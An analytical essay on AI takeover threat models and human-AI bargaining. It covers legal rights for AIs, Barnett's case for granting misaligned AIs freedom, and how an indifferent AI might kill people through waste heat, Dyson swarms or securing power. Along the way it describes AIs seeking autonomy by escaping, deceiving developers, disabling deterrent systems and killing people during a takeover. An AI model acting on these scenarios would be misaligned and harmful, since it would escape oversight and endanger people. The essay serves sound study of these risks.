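Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three kinds of rights that companies already have. Contract rights would let an AI trade a vaccine design for computing time and sue a buyer who didn't provide it. Property rights would let it keep what it earned. Tort rights would let it sue people who damaged it or its property.

A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce contracts for small trades, and in the model each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack, so peace becomes more valuable than war.

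This assumes that trading is likely to continue. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed. But suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that trading ends, perhaps because the developer replaces the AI. The expected total then can't exceed 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, however many trades the two sides plan. With these numbers, peace is worth more than a successful attack only if the chance of ending is below 0.06 percent per trade.

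Mutual trust matters too. Even if peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to attack does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to give AIs these rights early, while the AIs are weak. Humans could get more from weak AIs by exploiting them, so choosing to trade would be evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or make itself more capable, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They add that the law could fine an AI that owns property for breaking such rules, but this works only while the AI is weak enough for a court to collect the fine.

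Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither group could replace the other with machines.

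*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft from early 2025, changes the payoffs in the table to reflect how much the two sides already depend on each other. When an AI helps to run supply chains and power grids but could manage without people, a successful attack is worth 4,000 to it and peace 3,500, so attacking is still its best move. When it relies heavily on people to maintain and expand its data centres, a successful attack is worth 3,000 and peace 4,000. If this is right, trade protects people best while the AI needs their work, and better robots would weaken that protection.

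### Barnett's case for compromise

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports a similar policy. He expects AIs that can plan and act independently to arrive soon, and he expects some misaligned ones to seek autonomy by escaping or asking for it. Researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris work on ways to stop these AIs from gaining dangerous independence. Barnett would instead give AIs legal freedoms, so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people.

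His broader argument that AIs would choose lawful business over war is close to Fearon's. Economists often model people as caring nothing about strangers, yet these models don't predict constant war, and Barnett sees no reason AIs should be different. He also thinks humans' weakness would protect them in one respect, since AIs would gain little by killing people who could not threaten them.

Barnett also expects AIs to value the rule of law. Today's AIs will become obsolete as better ones arrive, so they would have a reason to uphold laws that protect owners who no longer produce much. Similarly, working people leave pensioners' savings alone, partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

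This is the weakest part of his case. Pensioners vote, and they have children who care about them. Landlords had neither protection in several communist revolutions, and they lost their land. Obsolete AIs could also protect themselves with a law that covered AIs but not humans.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* was partly a response to an online exchange between Barnett and another writer, Wei Dai. Goldstein accepts Barnett's premise that war is wasteful and that most conflicts end without it. The two differ over whether humans and AIs could agree on each side's odds of winning and trust each other to keep a deal.

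### What a person's work is worth

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. They might, even if AIs were better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would.

| | Chip designs per hour | Server repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it could make ten designs in the time it takes to do one repair. The person could make only half a design in the time they take to do one. Suppose the AI gives the person three designs, or something of equal value, for each repair. In an hour, the person does two repairs and gets six designs instead of making one. The AI gives up six designs, but doing those repairs itself would have taken the time it needs to make twenty. If the AI became even better at designing chips,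 its time would be more valuable and it would have more reason to hire people for repairs.

Yudkowsky explains the same principle with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, though he does not expect trade to save anyone. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but both countries still gain from trade. When Freedonia trades buns for Sylvania's hot dogs, the work Freedonia needs falls from 26 hours to 25, and the work Sylvania needs falls from 50 to 45.

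These examples compare trading with leaving each other alone, and leave out the possibility of taking what the other side has. Suppose the person works ten hours a day and makes 20 repairs, and the AI would have to give up 200 designs to make those repairs itself. Suppose also that the land and energy the person lives on could power machines that produce 500 designs a day. By taking the land and energy, the AI gains 500 designs a day and loses at most 200, even if the person had been working for nothing. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but can't produce enough to buy food and somewhere to live.

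The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area could supply very roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run around ten of today's most powerful AI chips. To be worth feeding, a person would have to do more for the AI than those chips could. Many people easily do today, because people are needed to build and repair the chips and panels. Once robots can do that work, it is hard to see how most people would.

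*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people already protected from it, but would not itself protect them. *AGI and War* argues that powerful people now trade with weaker ones because most of the value of production goes to human workers, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy most of what was worth having. If machines did the work, killing people would no longer destroy most of that value.

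Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They say that if an AI were limited by energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But if it were short of chips, it could go on hiring people, who don't need chips to live. They add that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. This could keep people employed for a while, but an AI that wanted to expand without limit would try to end its chip shortage too, and energy or land might then become the limit again.

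Soares takes the objection further in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an AI that could turn a person's atoms into "an even better trading partner" would do that instead of trading. Humans keep cows, he says, partly because they don't know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful. The atoms in a human body are worth little, though, since similar ones are abundant elsewhere. The argument is stronger when applied to the land and energy that keep a person alive. That version doesn't require exotic technology, only machines that use those resources better than the person does.

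### Ants

People often argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants can do many things people can't, and both sides would benefit even from a deal in which ants left a kitchen and people let them live. AIs, by contrast, can already talk to people. But the article adds that ants' abilities might stay useful to humans for longer than humans' abilities would to AIs, because AIs may eventually do everything humans can.

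Being able to talk also doesn't help if one side has nothing to bargain with. Goldstein says his argument applies only to AIs with roughly human-level power, not to dramatically stronger ones. He compares the stronger AIs to people stepping on anthills, who lose almost nothing by doing so.

In the earlier example, suppose the AI has a 99.9 percent chance of winning and the war would leave it only 0.1 worse off. Humans could then bargain for at most 0.2 out of 100. That share of the Sun's energy would be more than enough for everyone, but with that share of Earth's farmland, nearly everyone would starve. The AI could have a reason to refuse even this deal if it expected to become still stronger.

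Salib and Goldstein think an AI would need extraordinary abilities to lose almost nothing by going to war. It would have to make weapons at almost no cost, keep factories and power stations intact, and win before humans could destroy them out of spite. But they accept that if the first AIs that people consider for legal rights are already this powerful, humans will die whether or not they grant those rights.

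*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is more optimistic about very strong AIs. It starts with an AI that people can punish for stealing, then removes people's advantages one at a time. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still has a reason to let them keep some of what they produce. Suppose people produce 100 a year when the AI takes 40, but only enough to survive once it has taken everything. Over ten years, the AI gets 400 by taking 40 a year, compared with 100 by taking everything in the first year.

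The last case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid them in advance, since it can't steal what they haven't produced. The paper concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

These are good reasons for an AI not to steal from people whose work it needs, but they apply only if humans produce something the AI couldn't get more efficiently by using the same land and energy itself. For example, a farmer's threat to stop growing wheat wouldn't deter an AI that wants to cover the field with solar panels.

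### Making a deal believable

One way to solve a commitment problem is to make a party lose more if it breaks the deal. In the earlier example, humans had a reason to strike first because an AI with a 95 percent chance of winning would leave them at most 15. If the AI stood to lose 20 from a war instead of 10, humans could hold out for 25 even after it became stronger. That is more than the 20 they expect from fighting now, so they would no longer have that reason to strike first.

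Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This would hurt the AI more than humans, who can live without such chips. Even a system that worked only some of the time would lower the AI's expected gain from a takeover. But an AI planning a takeover would try to disable the system first, and a false alarm could destroy the industry needlessly.

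*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026) mentions that AIs could post bonds for good behaviour, which are valuable property they lose if they break the rules. This could deter fraud or theft by an AI that expects the courts to survive. It would do less to prevent a takeover, because an AI that won could take its bond back unless humans had arranged to destroy the property.

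Humans' promises have to be believable too. Thornley and MacAskill's 2026 proposal to pay risk-averse AIs for cooperating depends on the AI thinking it will probably get the money. An AI that can't own property or go to court has only its developer's promise to rely on. Developers also test AIs in invented situations, so an AI might reasonably suspect that a generous offer was another test. Legal rights would help with the first problem, and a company's record of keeping its promises to AIs might help with the second.

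AIs might also help to enforce agreements. *Freeing Thucydides* mainly discusses deals between human leaders, who might let AIs they already trusted negotiate terms and carry them out. The leaders wouldn't have to trust these AIs completely, because the agreement would only have to be better than the alternative, such as a pre-emptive war. A deal between humans and a misaligned AI, however, would need an enforcing AI that both sides trusted and that was strong enough to stop either from cheating. If developers could reliably build an AI like that, they would already have solved much of the problem that made the deal necessary.

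## How people could die without the AI wanting it

If bargaining fails and AIs end up running the world's industry and armies, with no human able to overrule them, people could die even if no AI is hostile to them. Heat from AI-run factories could make Earth unlivable, or the AIs could take the sunlight and land that people need for food. They might also kill people to make their hold on power safer.

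In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive. The most likely cause would be industrial expansion, in which AIs very rapidly expand machinery, energy use and mining, first on Earth and then in space. Greenblatt also considers AIs that actively want people dead, but thinks they are unlikely.

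### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. This heat barely affects the climate today, because the world uses about 20 trillion watts while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, nearly 6,000 times as much. But an industry that kept doubling its energy use would soon produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much a planet would warm. It heats up until it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry releases a fraction f of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the surface temperature rises from T to

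T × (1 + f)<sup>1/4</sup>

Here T is in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin. If industry releases a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature rises to 288 × 1.1<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 295 kelvin, a warming of about 7 degrees. The warming is about 6 degrees if we start from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space. That industry would use about 600 times as much energy as the world does today, a little over nine doublings.

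Balbi and Lingam cite research on how much warming would be dangerous. The last two columns of the table show what their formula gives for each level of warming.

| Warming | Expected effect | Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings above today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 9 percent | 9 |
| 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for humans and similar mammals | 18 percent | 10 |
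| 42 degrees | Earth begins to lose its water | 72 percent | 12 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, so Balbi and Lingam expect the real warming to be greater. But it gives the temperature Earth would eventually reach, and the oceans would delay much of the warming by years or decades. That delay wouldn't help for long if industry kept doubling.

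Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, and at that rate nine doublings would take more than 300 years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suggest that robot factories that build more robot factories might at first double in about a year. If energy use grew at the same pace, Earth would be on course for 12 degrees of warming about ten years after robot industry reached the size of today's economy.

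Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than nuclear reactors, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed Earth anyway. With perfect panels, the added heat would be about 30 percent of the power they supplied. But to run an industry 600 times the size of today's, panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would need more area than all the land on Earth, leaving nowhere to grow food.

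80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes waste heat as the physical limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around, and predicts that it will push industry into space. An AI indifferent to humans would also have reason to move industry there, since hot air makes machines harder to cool. But computer chips keep working at temperatures that would kill a person, so the heat might not become a problem for the AI until long after harvests had failed.

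### Sunlight and matter

People could die even if the AI moved its industry into space. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm). In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that Earth would then freeze. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that infrared radiation from the collectors could instead cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The outcome would depend on where the collectors were, but crops would fail either way.

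The AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth. This would take some planning, because collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth, and the gap would drift out of line. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock and metal into space probes.

Soares also mentions burning the biosphere for fuel. He estimates from memory that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, which is roughly right for land. All living things together contain something like 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. Burning them all would therefore save the AI very little time, and the heat and the lost sunlight are much greater dangers.

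An AI with modest wants might do none of this. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that one ambitious AI is enough. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that keep working on hard problems, and he expects such AIs to keep finding uses for more energy. Greenblatt also expects AIs to expand fast if even some of those in power want to, unless the others make a deal with them or fight them.

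### Killing to gain power or keep it

An AI that is still fighting for control might kill people because they can resist. Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, suggests that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. Greenblatt adds that failed takeovers could kill many people without putting any AI in charge. Having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. An AI that had won only partial control might kill most of the survivors to stop them from regaining control.

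It is hard to say how many people would die this way. Most human coups kill few people, partly because the plotters want a working country to rule. An indifferent AI might not need one. But mass killing could provoke the survivors to fight back harder, and an AI that depended on human allies or workers would lose them. Greenblatt thinks most people could die, or almost nobody, and expects weaker AIs to kill more.

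This sort of killing doesn't have to end in extinction, because it stops being useful once the survivors can't threaten the AI. Waste heat, however, keeps rising as long as industry on Earth grows.

### What it would cost to spare people

Sparing people would take only a tiny share of the resources an AI might eventually own. Christiano guesses that killing humans would get an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. He notes that most societies would willingly spend much more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment and treating fictional characters well.

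Almost all an AI would lose by sheltering people is time. It could let its industry grow until shelters were easy to build, then hold back just long enough to move people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guesses a month rather than a year.

Even an AI that planned to exist for billions of years would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, a spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year. The reachable volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷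 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

The table converts this into shares for different delays, and into the same share of a world economy producing $100 trillion a year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Same share of yearly world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | $55 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 |

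Christiano's range therefore covers delays from about two days to five years, and a month falls well inside it. Ord finds that the shares hardly change for spacecraft speeds from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light, but they depend on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, as most cosmologists expect.

The result is similar for an AI that never leaves the solar system. The Sun will keep shining for about 5 billion years, so a month's sunlight is about one part in 60 billion of what remains.

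In absolute terms, a month's delay means losing about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. Ord argues that the share lost usually matters more. For example, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster.

The cost also depends on what the AI tries to save. In descending order, Greenblatt's options are:

- **Preserving Earth's biosphere.** The AI would have to limit its waste heat, move industry into space early and leave Earth its sunlight. Greenblatt still expects this to cost less than a billionth of all resources. The sunlight alone is 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output, which is a tiny loss to an AI confined to the solar system and almost nothing to one with billions of galaxies.
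- **Keeping people in shelters.** The AI could ruin the rest of the planet. A generous 10,000 watts for each of 8 billion people would take about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output, so the main cost would be the delay while it built the shelters and moved people in.
- **Keeping only scanned minds.** The AI would scan people's brains and run or store their minds as software, if such a thing is possible. Greenblatt puts the cost at about a trillionth of all resources, or less. Many people would regard this as death, and Greenblatt counts it as death too unless the person would accept it after thinking it over.

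An AI that spared people using as few resources as possible would therefore choose an outcome most of them would hate. Even if its motive were strong enough to keep everyone alive, it might still let the oceans and forests be destroyed.

### When any cost is too much

An indifferent AI would not spare humans just because doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares's page gives a similar example: most people could easily keep a pile of 41 stones at home, but hardly anyone does.

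As Soares said of the asteroids, an indifferent AI can use resources in space and still take Earth's. If sparing people sets back its goals at all, the AI has a reason not to spare them and no reason of its own to do so.

An indifferent AI might not bother to collect the atoms in every tree or human body, just as people don't pick up every coin they see. This could save people from being killed for their atoms. It would not protect them from waste heat that makes Earth too hot or a Dyson swarm that blocks their sunlight, because the AI would have to make an effort to keep them alive in those cases.

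But sparing people would use few of the AI's resources, so even a tiny preference for or against their survival could outweigh what it would gain by not sparing them. Christiano criticised Soares for not discussing this. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that was truly indifferent. Their disagreement is mostly about what an AI would want, and Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human deaths than several others. A slight motive to spare people might come from the AI's training, or from other agents that would reward it for doing so.

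### What raises the cost

An AI can lose much more from a short delay if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every year, and each will end up with a share of the universe in proportion to its industry. If one pauses its growth for a month to shelter people, its industry falls to 94 percent of its rival's, and its final share drops from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. That loss of 1.4 percent of the universe is almost a billion times what an AI without rivals would lose from a month's delay. If the industries doubled every month, the same pause would reduce its share to a third.

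Christiano thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly increases the total resources AIs can have, but it can greatly increase one AI's share, because a small lead might decide who wins a war.

The two AIs could avoid this by both pausing, which would bring the loss back down to one part in 60 billion, but they would have to trust each other to do it, so this is another commitment problem. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead early on. Another commenter on his post pointed out that several AIs could also agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out of the deal. Peace would reduce what the AIs lose by sparing people, but at least one AI would still have to want to spare them.

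Impatience has a similar effect. Greenblatt says that a very slight motive might not be enough if the AI would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. Even an AI that valued each year 1 percent less than the one before would lose about one part in 1,200, or 50 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would.

Impatience also gives an AI less reason to take over, and Greenblatt adds that it makes the AI more willing to accept a deal. This is reassuring about very impatient AIs, but much less so about mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would still value a reward ten years away at about 90 percent of its full worth. It would have nearly as much reason to take over as a patient AI, and much more reason to hurry afterwards.

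An AI would also give up more by sparing people if it wants something from Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet into a giant data centre. If it left half of Earth to people, it would lose half of what it wanted, however many other planets it could have.

Finally, an AI that isn't sure of winning might have to accept a greater risk of defeat to spare people. Suppose killing much of humanity would raise its chance of staying in power from 98 to 99 percent. Sparing those people would mean giving up 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain, which is 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Greenblatt thinks a very slight motive to spare people is unlikely to prevent many such deaths, though a strong one could. A few years later, with its power secure, the same AI might have been able to spare those people and lose almost nothing.

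## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

An AI with no rivals would lose only about one part in 60 billion of its resources by pausing for a month to shelter people. Even slight concern for humans, meaning a very small weight on their surviving or doing well, might therefore be enough for it to spare them. Such an AI would not be indifferent, so premise 1 would be false, but it could still be misaligned and take power. Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to have this concern and whether the concern would do people any good.

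### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano points out that societies make small sacrifices for things they barely care about. One of his examples, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, is showing respect to gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on helping any weaker creatures it met. A millionth of world output is about $100 million a year, and the largest American animal charity alone spends more than that. Since humans are our main example of an intelligent mind, he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

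He expects some kindness because minds are messy. Evolution and training both produce many loosely connected preferences rather than a short list of goals, and the more preferences there are, the better the chance that at least one favours people. Suppose each of an AI's preferences has a one in a thousand chance of being a wish to leave existing people alone. An AI with a single preference would have a 0.1 percent chance of having that wish, and an AI with a thousand independent preferences would have about a 63 percent chance. Preferences that come from the same training aren't independent, so the second AI's true chance would be lower.

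Competition would do little to remove such a small preference. If an AI grew a millionth more slowly than its rivals because it was looking after people, it would be only 0.007 percent behind by the time they had doubled in size a hundred times. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for being helpful, which looks like a more direct route to kindness than anything evolution did. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance that an AI would care a little as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. He counts caring in either direction, so this includes an AI that slightly wants people to die.

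Soares and Yudkowsky reply that human kindness has particular causes that an AI may not share. One, according to *Niceness is unnatural*, is that people are good at spotting cheats and those who want a deal but don't care about the other side, so caring about others in a way they can check is an advantage. An AI's developers also reward it for seeming to care, but they can't yet read its motives reliably, so a convincing pretence could earn the same reward as real care.

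Christiano thinks that a long list of such causes supports his view. If ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, kindness is not a fluke, and other minds probably have their own mixture of causes. He finds a different argument against his view more compelling. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to see when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. If kindness is often a handicap in that training, it will eventually disappear. Training an AI to answer medical questions probably wouldn't remove its kindness, but training it to drive competitors out of business might.

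We can't infer from one kind species that kindness is common, but the example makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have none. Soares partly agrees, and considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He is mainly unsure what that something would be.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares says that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. The difficulty he has in mind is getting the AI to care about the right thing, which is no easier when the concern is weak.

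On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that cares slightly about humans to a conservationist. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the technology, because they also want other things. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

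Even an undistorted desire for people to get what they want could have bad results. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions.

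The AI might also prefer something else to people. A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes thinks that a concern for humans left over from failed alignment would nearly always produce crude simulated humans who constantly praise the AI. Because real people complain, a system trained on human approval could well prefer the simulated ones.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness avoids most of this without any deep theory of what people want. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you're doing, you try something else. He thinks only an unusual helper, perhaps a strict utilitarian, would go ahead with help that the recipients regarded as no better than murder. Soares worries more about people who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compares them to teenagers who gain the power to commit permanently to their foolish philosophies.

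Christiano's reply is a good argument that people would survive. Nearly everyone objects to being killed, and an AI that cared at all about people's wishes could easily find this out. The reply is less reassuring about how people would live, and it doesn't help if the AI cares about something that merely resembles people. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to warp existing humans rather than kill them.

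*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more hopeful view of such a life. It argues that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity's future going has no reason to do so badly, within whatever resources it sets aside. It also argues that people could still make their own decisions in a world an AI had optimised, just as they can in a world governed by the laws of physics. But humans would still have no say over how many resources the AI set aside.

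### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. He uses the comparison only to answer people who say that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could buy only about 2.2 billion things at $77 each before his money ran out, so if he chose them at random, he would be very unlikely to pick any particular one.

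Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, or about 0.06 percent of $170 billion. That fraction is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But Arnault chooses the causes, so someone who expected money from him would probably not get any.

Another commenter pointed out that humans would only be asking to keep something they already have. A satirical reply imagined a future model, GPT-100, explaining that if it preserved an Earth for humans, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Humans differ from most possible good causes in that an AI expanding from Earth has to do something about them. It can overlook a charity it has never heard of, but building factories across a continent would affect the people who live there.

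The essay refutes the argument it responds to, but it doesn't address Christiano's, which is about whether an AI would want to spare people, not whether it would have the resources to do so.

### A slight weight is not a slight share

Christiano and Greenblatt usually describe slight concern as a share of resources, such as a billionth. But an AI could also care slightly by giving people a small fixed weight:

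value = output + w × (number of people alive)

This AI keeps people alive only if w times their number is more than the output it would lose by doing so. The reader who expected simulated admirers also suggested illustrative figures, in which killing a person counts as a loss of 1 to the AI and a star is worth 1,000. The 8 billion people alive are then worth as much to it as 8 million stars.

If the AI can't leave the solar system, the most it can lose by sparing people is one star, and it would give up the entire Sun to keep them alive. If it can spread through the reachable universe, a month's delay loses it about 25 billion stars, which is more than 3,000 times what everyone on Earth is worth to it. With these numbers, it would delay its expansion by only about 14 minutes to spare people.

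The AI gives each person the same weight in both cases. To wait a month, it would have to value each person at more than three stars, which hardly sounds like slight concern, even though waiting would lose it only one part in 60 billion of what it could have. Training tasks don't involve choosing between a person and a star, so there is little reason to expect the weight to be high enough.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made a similar point with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that this person has only a slight preference, whereas caring slightly means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be. A billionth of the AI's resources would cover the month's delay 60 times over, and a trillionth would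 cover just under two days. Greenblatt's definition makes slight caring a stronger assumption than it first seems. Even an AI that cared slightly in this sense might never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at tiny priorities unrelated to anything else they are doing, though an AI running a vast expansion might manage better.

### When the sum comes out differently

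A slight concern for humans can be enough if extra resources matter less to the AI the more it has. If each doubling of its output is worth the same to it, losing one part in 60 billion of that output loses it about a 42-billionth of the value of a doubling, whether it owns one star or a billion galaxies. It would wait if it valued all living people together more than that. The risk-averse AI that Thornley and MacAskill describe, which is almost satisfied with $394, would lose practically nothing by waiting.

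A slight concern for humans might not be enough if the AI has many goals. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a hundred goals, at least one of them can probably always use a little more energy. Once the other goals had nearly all they needed, the AI would spend what was left on that one, and its concern for people would have to compete with it. Having more preferences makes an AI more likely to favour people, as Christiano's point about messy minds suggests, but also more likely to have a goal that is never satisfied.

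A firm rule against harming anyone who already exists would forbid an AI from killing people, whatever it would gain. A commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture are likely to acquire a similar respect for the boundaries of any being that matters morally. This would give an AI a reason to leave existing humans alone, though not to create new ones, and it would protect a species of octopus people just as well. Greenblatt also finds this type of caring plausible, and suggests that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

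The formula counts people without regard to who they are, so it doesn't protect anyone in particular. An AI could score higher on it by letting today's 8 billion people die, expanding at full speed, and later raising 80 billion new people on a few spare planets.

Respect for those who already exist might also fail to protect humans. A rule against only deliberate killing would still let the AI allow people to die from waste heat. The AI might also drop the rule after thinking about it. One of Christiano's critics expected to stop giving special weight, after long reflection, to beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have lived instead. Christiano doubts that most people would reach that conclusion, and nobody knows what an AI would conclude.

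### How humans treat animals

The fall in horse numbers that Soares mentions took the United States from about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The country now has roughly 7 million horses. This gives Christiano some support, since people's fairly mild liking for horses has been enough to keep millions of these large, expensive animals, though it didn't prevent the earlier fall of nearly 90 percent.

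Factory farming looks worse for Christiano's argument. Farmers kill about 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and many of the animals spend their lives crowded together indoors. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, but many buy the cheaper eggs anyway. Christiano accepts that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, and claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. If cheap meat and eggs save people even a thousandth of their income, that is 60 million times the share an AI would lose by waiting a month. So factory farming is consistent with slight concern, but it is a bad sign for humans if sparing them would require a real sacrifice.

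The egg industry also shows that being kept alive can be worse than being left alone. An AI that no longer needed human workers would have no obvious reason to keep people the way the industry keeps hens, but an AI with a distorted interest in people might.

The most encouraging numbers come from conservation. Governments protect about 17 percent of the world's land, a far bigger share than people would need an AI to leave them, although much of it would be unprofitable to farm. But conservationists mostly protect species, not individual animals. New Zealand is trying to wipe out its rats, stoats and possums to save native birds. An AI that valued humanity as conservationists value a species might keep a few thousand healthy people and see no reason to keep the rest.

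Pets are a closer example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. People love their dogs, but because people like flat faces, they have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that it is better to be a happy pet than to be dead. That is hard to dispute, but it concedes that an AI with some concern for humans might still keep them as pets.

The way people treat animals therefore supports Christiano's claim that the powerful will often make small sacrifices for the weak, but it gives less support to the hope that everyone would survive, or live as they wished. Unlike pugs, though, people can tell an AI what they want.

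### What evidence would help

The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) sympathises both with Yudkowsky and Soares and with people who reason from today's language models. In Byrnes's view, careful thought about superintelligence gives good reason to expect it to be ruthless unless someone invents a new way to align it.

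Both sides expect a model to say it cares about people and to treat them well in ordinary use, so observing this does little to settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time needn't be 95 percent nice underneath. Cases where the two sides expect different behavior would provide more useful evidence.

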